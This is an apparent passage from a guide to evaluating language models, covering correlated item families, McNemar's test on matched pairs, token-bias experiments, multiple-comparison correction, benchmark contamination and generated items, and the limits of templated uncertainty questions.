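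Items from the same family aren't independent, because a model that fails one will often fail the others. Suppose the 400 items form 50 families of eight and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The test is then only as informative as 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 129 independent items, and the margin of error grows to about 7 points. A program can easily generate new families, so adding families is better than adding variants to old ones. Running the same item ten times doesn't help much either, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of items.

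### Comparing matched pairs

Matched pairs allow a more sensitive comparison than two separate scores. Suppose a tester takes one worded item and its numeric twin from each of 400 families and gets these invented results:

| | Words right | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers right | 290 | 40 |
| Numbers wrong | 20 | 50 |

The model got 82.5% right with numbers and 77.5% with words. If these scores came from two unrelated sets of items, a five-point difference could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.08). But 340 pairs had the same result in both versions and tell us nothing about the difference. McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs that changed:

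statistic = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

If the wording made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally common, and a statistic at least this large would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). So the tester can be fairly confident that the model does worse with words.

This use of the test comes from *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads, and a model has a token bias if changing some of them, without changing the logic, shifts its answers in a predictable direction. One experiment used Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem about Linda, whom people tend to think more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Jiang and colleagues gave models this problem as a worked example before 500 similar ones. When they changed "Linda" to "Bob" in the example, every model they tested did worse, including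 GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now outdated.

In another experiment, with 400 problems, Jiang and colleagues replaced the tempting extra detail with an irrelevant one. For example, a man passionate about his cultural heritage might be "a law enforcement worker" who also "learns to play the ukulele", instead of one who helps to preserve that heritage. Accuracy rose in nearly every comparison. They conclude that models depend mainly on surface patterns and do not yet genuinely reason. The tests support the claim that these patterns affect answers, but a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when a name changes may still be reasoning on most items.

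McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out. If a new name turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the statistic is zero, even though 60 answers changed. A tester should also report how many answers changed and compare that with how many change when the model answers the identical item twice.

Testing many models raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 models and a threshold of p = 0.05, we would expect one to fall below it by chance. Jiang and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 20, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 / 20, and so on. It counts every result as significant up to the last one that falls within its limit. A single p-value of 0.01 would not pass if the other 19 models showed no effect.

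### New items for each test

A public test loses value once models have trained on it. In an extreme demonstration, *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on 200 public science questions until it knew all the answers. It scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%, which shows that memorisation can put a weaker model ahead. On 100 newly generated questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. With that few questions, a seven-point difference is within the margin of error unless a paired comparison shows otherwise.

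A program that builds items from templates can produce new ones for every test. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates reasoning problems whose solutions a computer can check, and compared 101 models on them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation by asking models to guess a missing part of a test item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on newly generated items than on items from existing public tests. This check is less useful for simple templates, because a model could fill in "Above 55%" from the pattern of the other options without having seen the item.

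New names and objects don't fully solve the problem, because a model can learn the template. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, an open model, on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half it hadn't seen. When reworded problems made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, similar to their estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

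The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, although the evidence for this is weaker with MuSR. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the test related to MuSR, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so that test may have been too hard to show any improvement. Developers use filters to remove test items from training data, but no single filtering method caught more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had found.

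Two items about unrelated facts that use the same likelihood words are effectively duplicates, because a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. A tester should therefore keep some sentence frames and word pairs private and compare scores on the private and public ones. If a model does well only on the public frames, it has probably learned the templates. The private frames must be as difficult as the public ones, which the tester can check with people or with older models that finished training before the public frames appeared.

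### What templates cannot measure

Templates leave out most of the ways people express doubt. "I'd be amazed if she missed the train" suggests a high probability she will catch it, but it contains no likelihood word. A language model can rewrite templates in freer English, as in the test by Schrader and colleagues. But each rewrite needs checking, and some errors remained in that test even after months of correction.

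Tone can also change what a sentence means. "Oh, very likely" may be sincere or sarcastic, and stressing "possible" in "It's *possible*" can make the chance sound remote. A model given a written template with no surrounding conversation has none of the clues that people use to tell which meaning is intended.

The templated statements also leave out the speaker's reasons for hedging. A speaker may hedge out of tact, a lawyer may write "likely" to avoid blame, and a manager may say "almost certain" to reassure a client. No formula gives the probability that a listener should infer in such cases. A tester could add a speaker with a motive and collect people's interpretations, but the score would then measure agreement with those people, and a high score on the parcel and bicycle examples would not predict that agreement.
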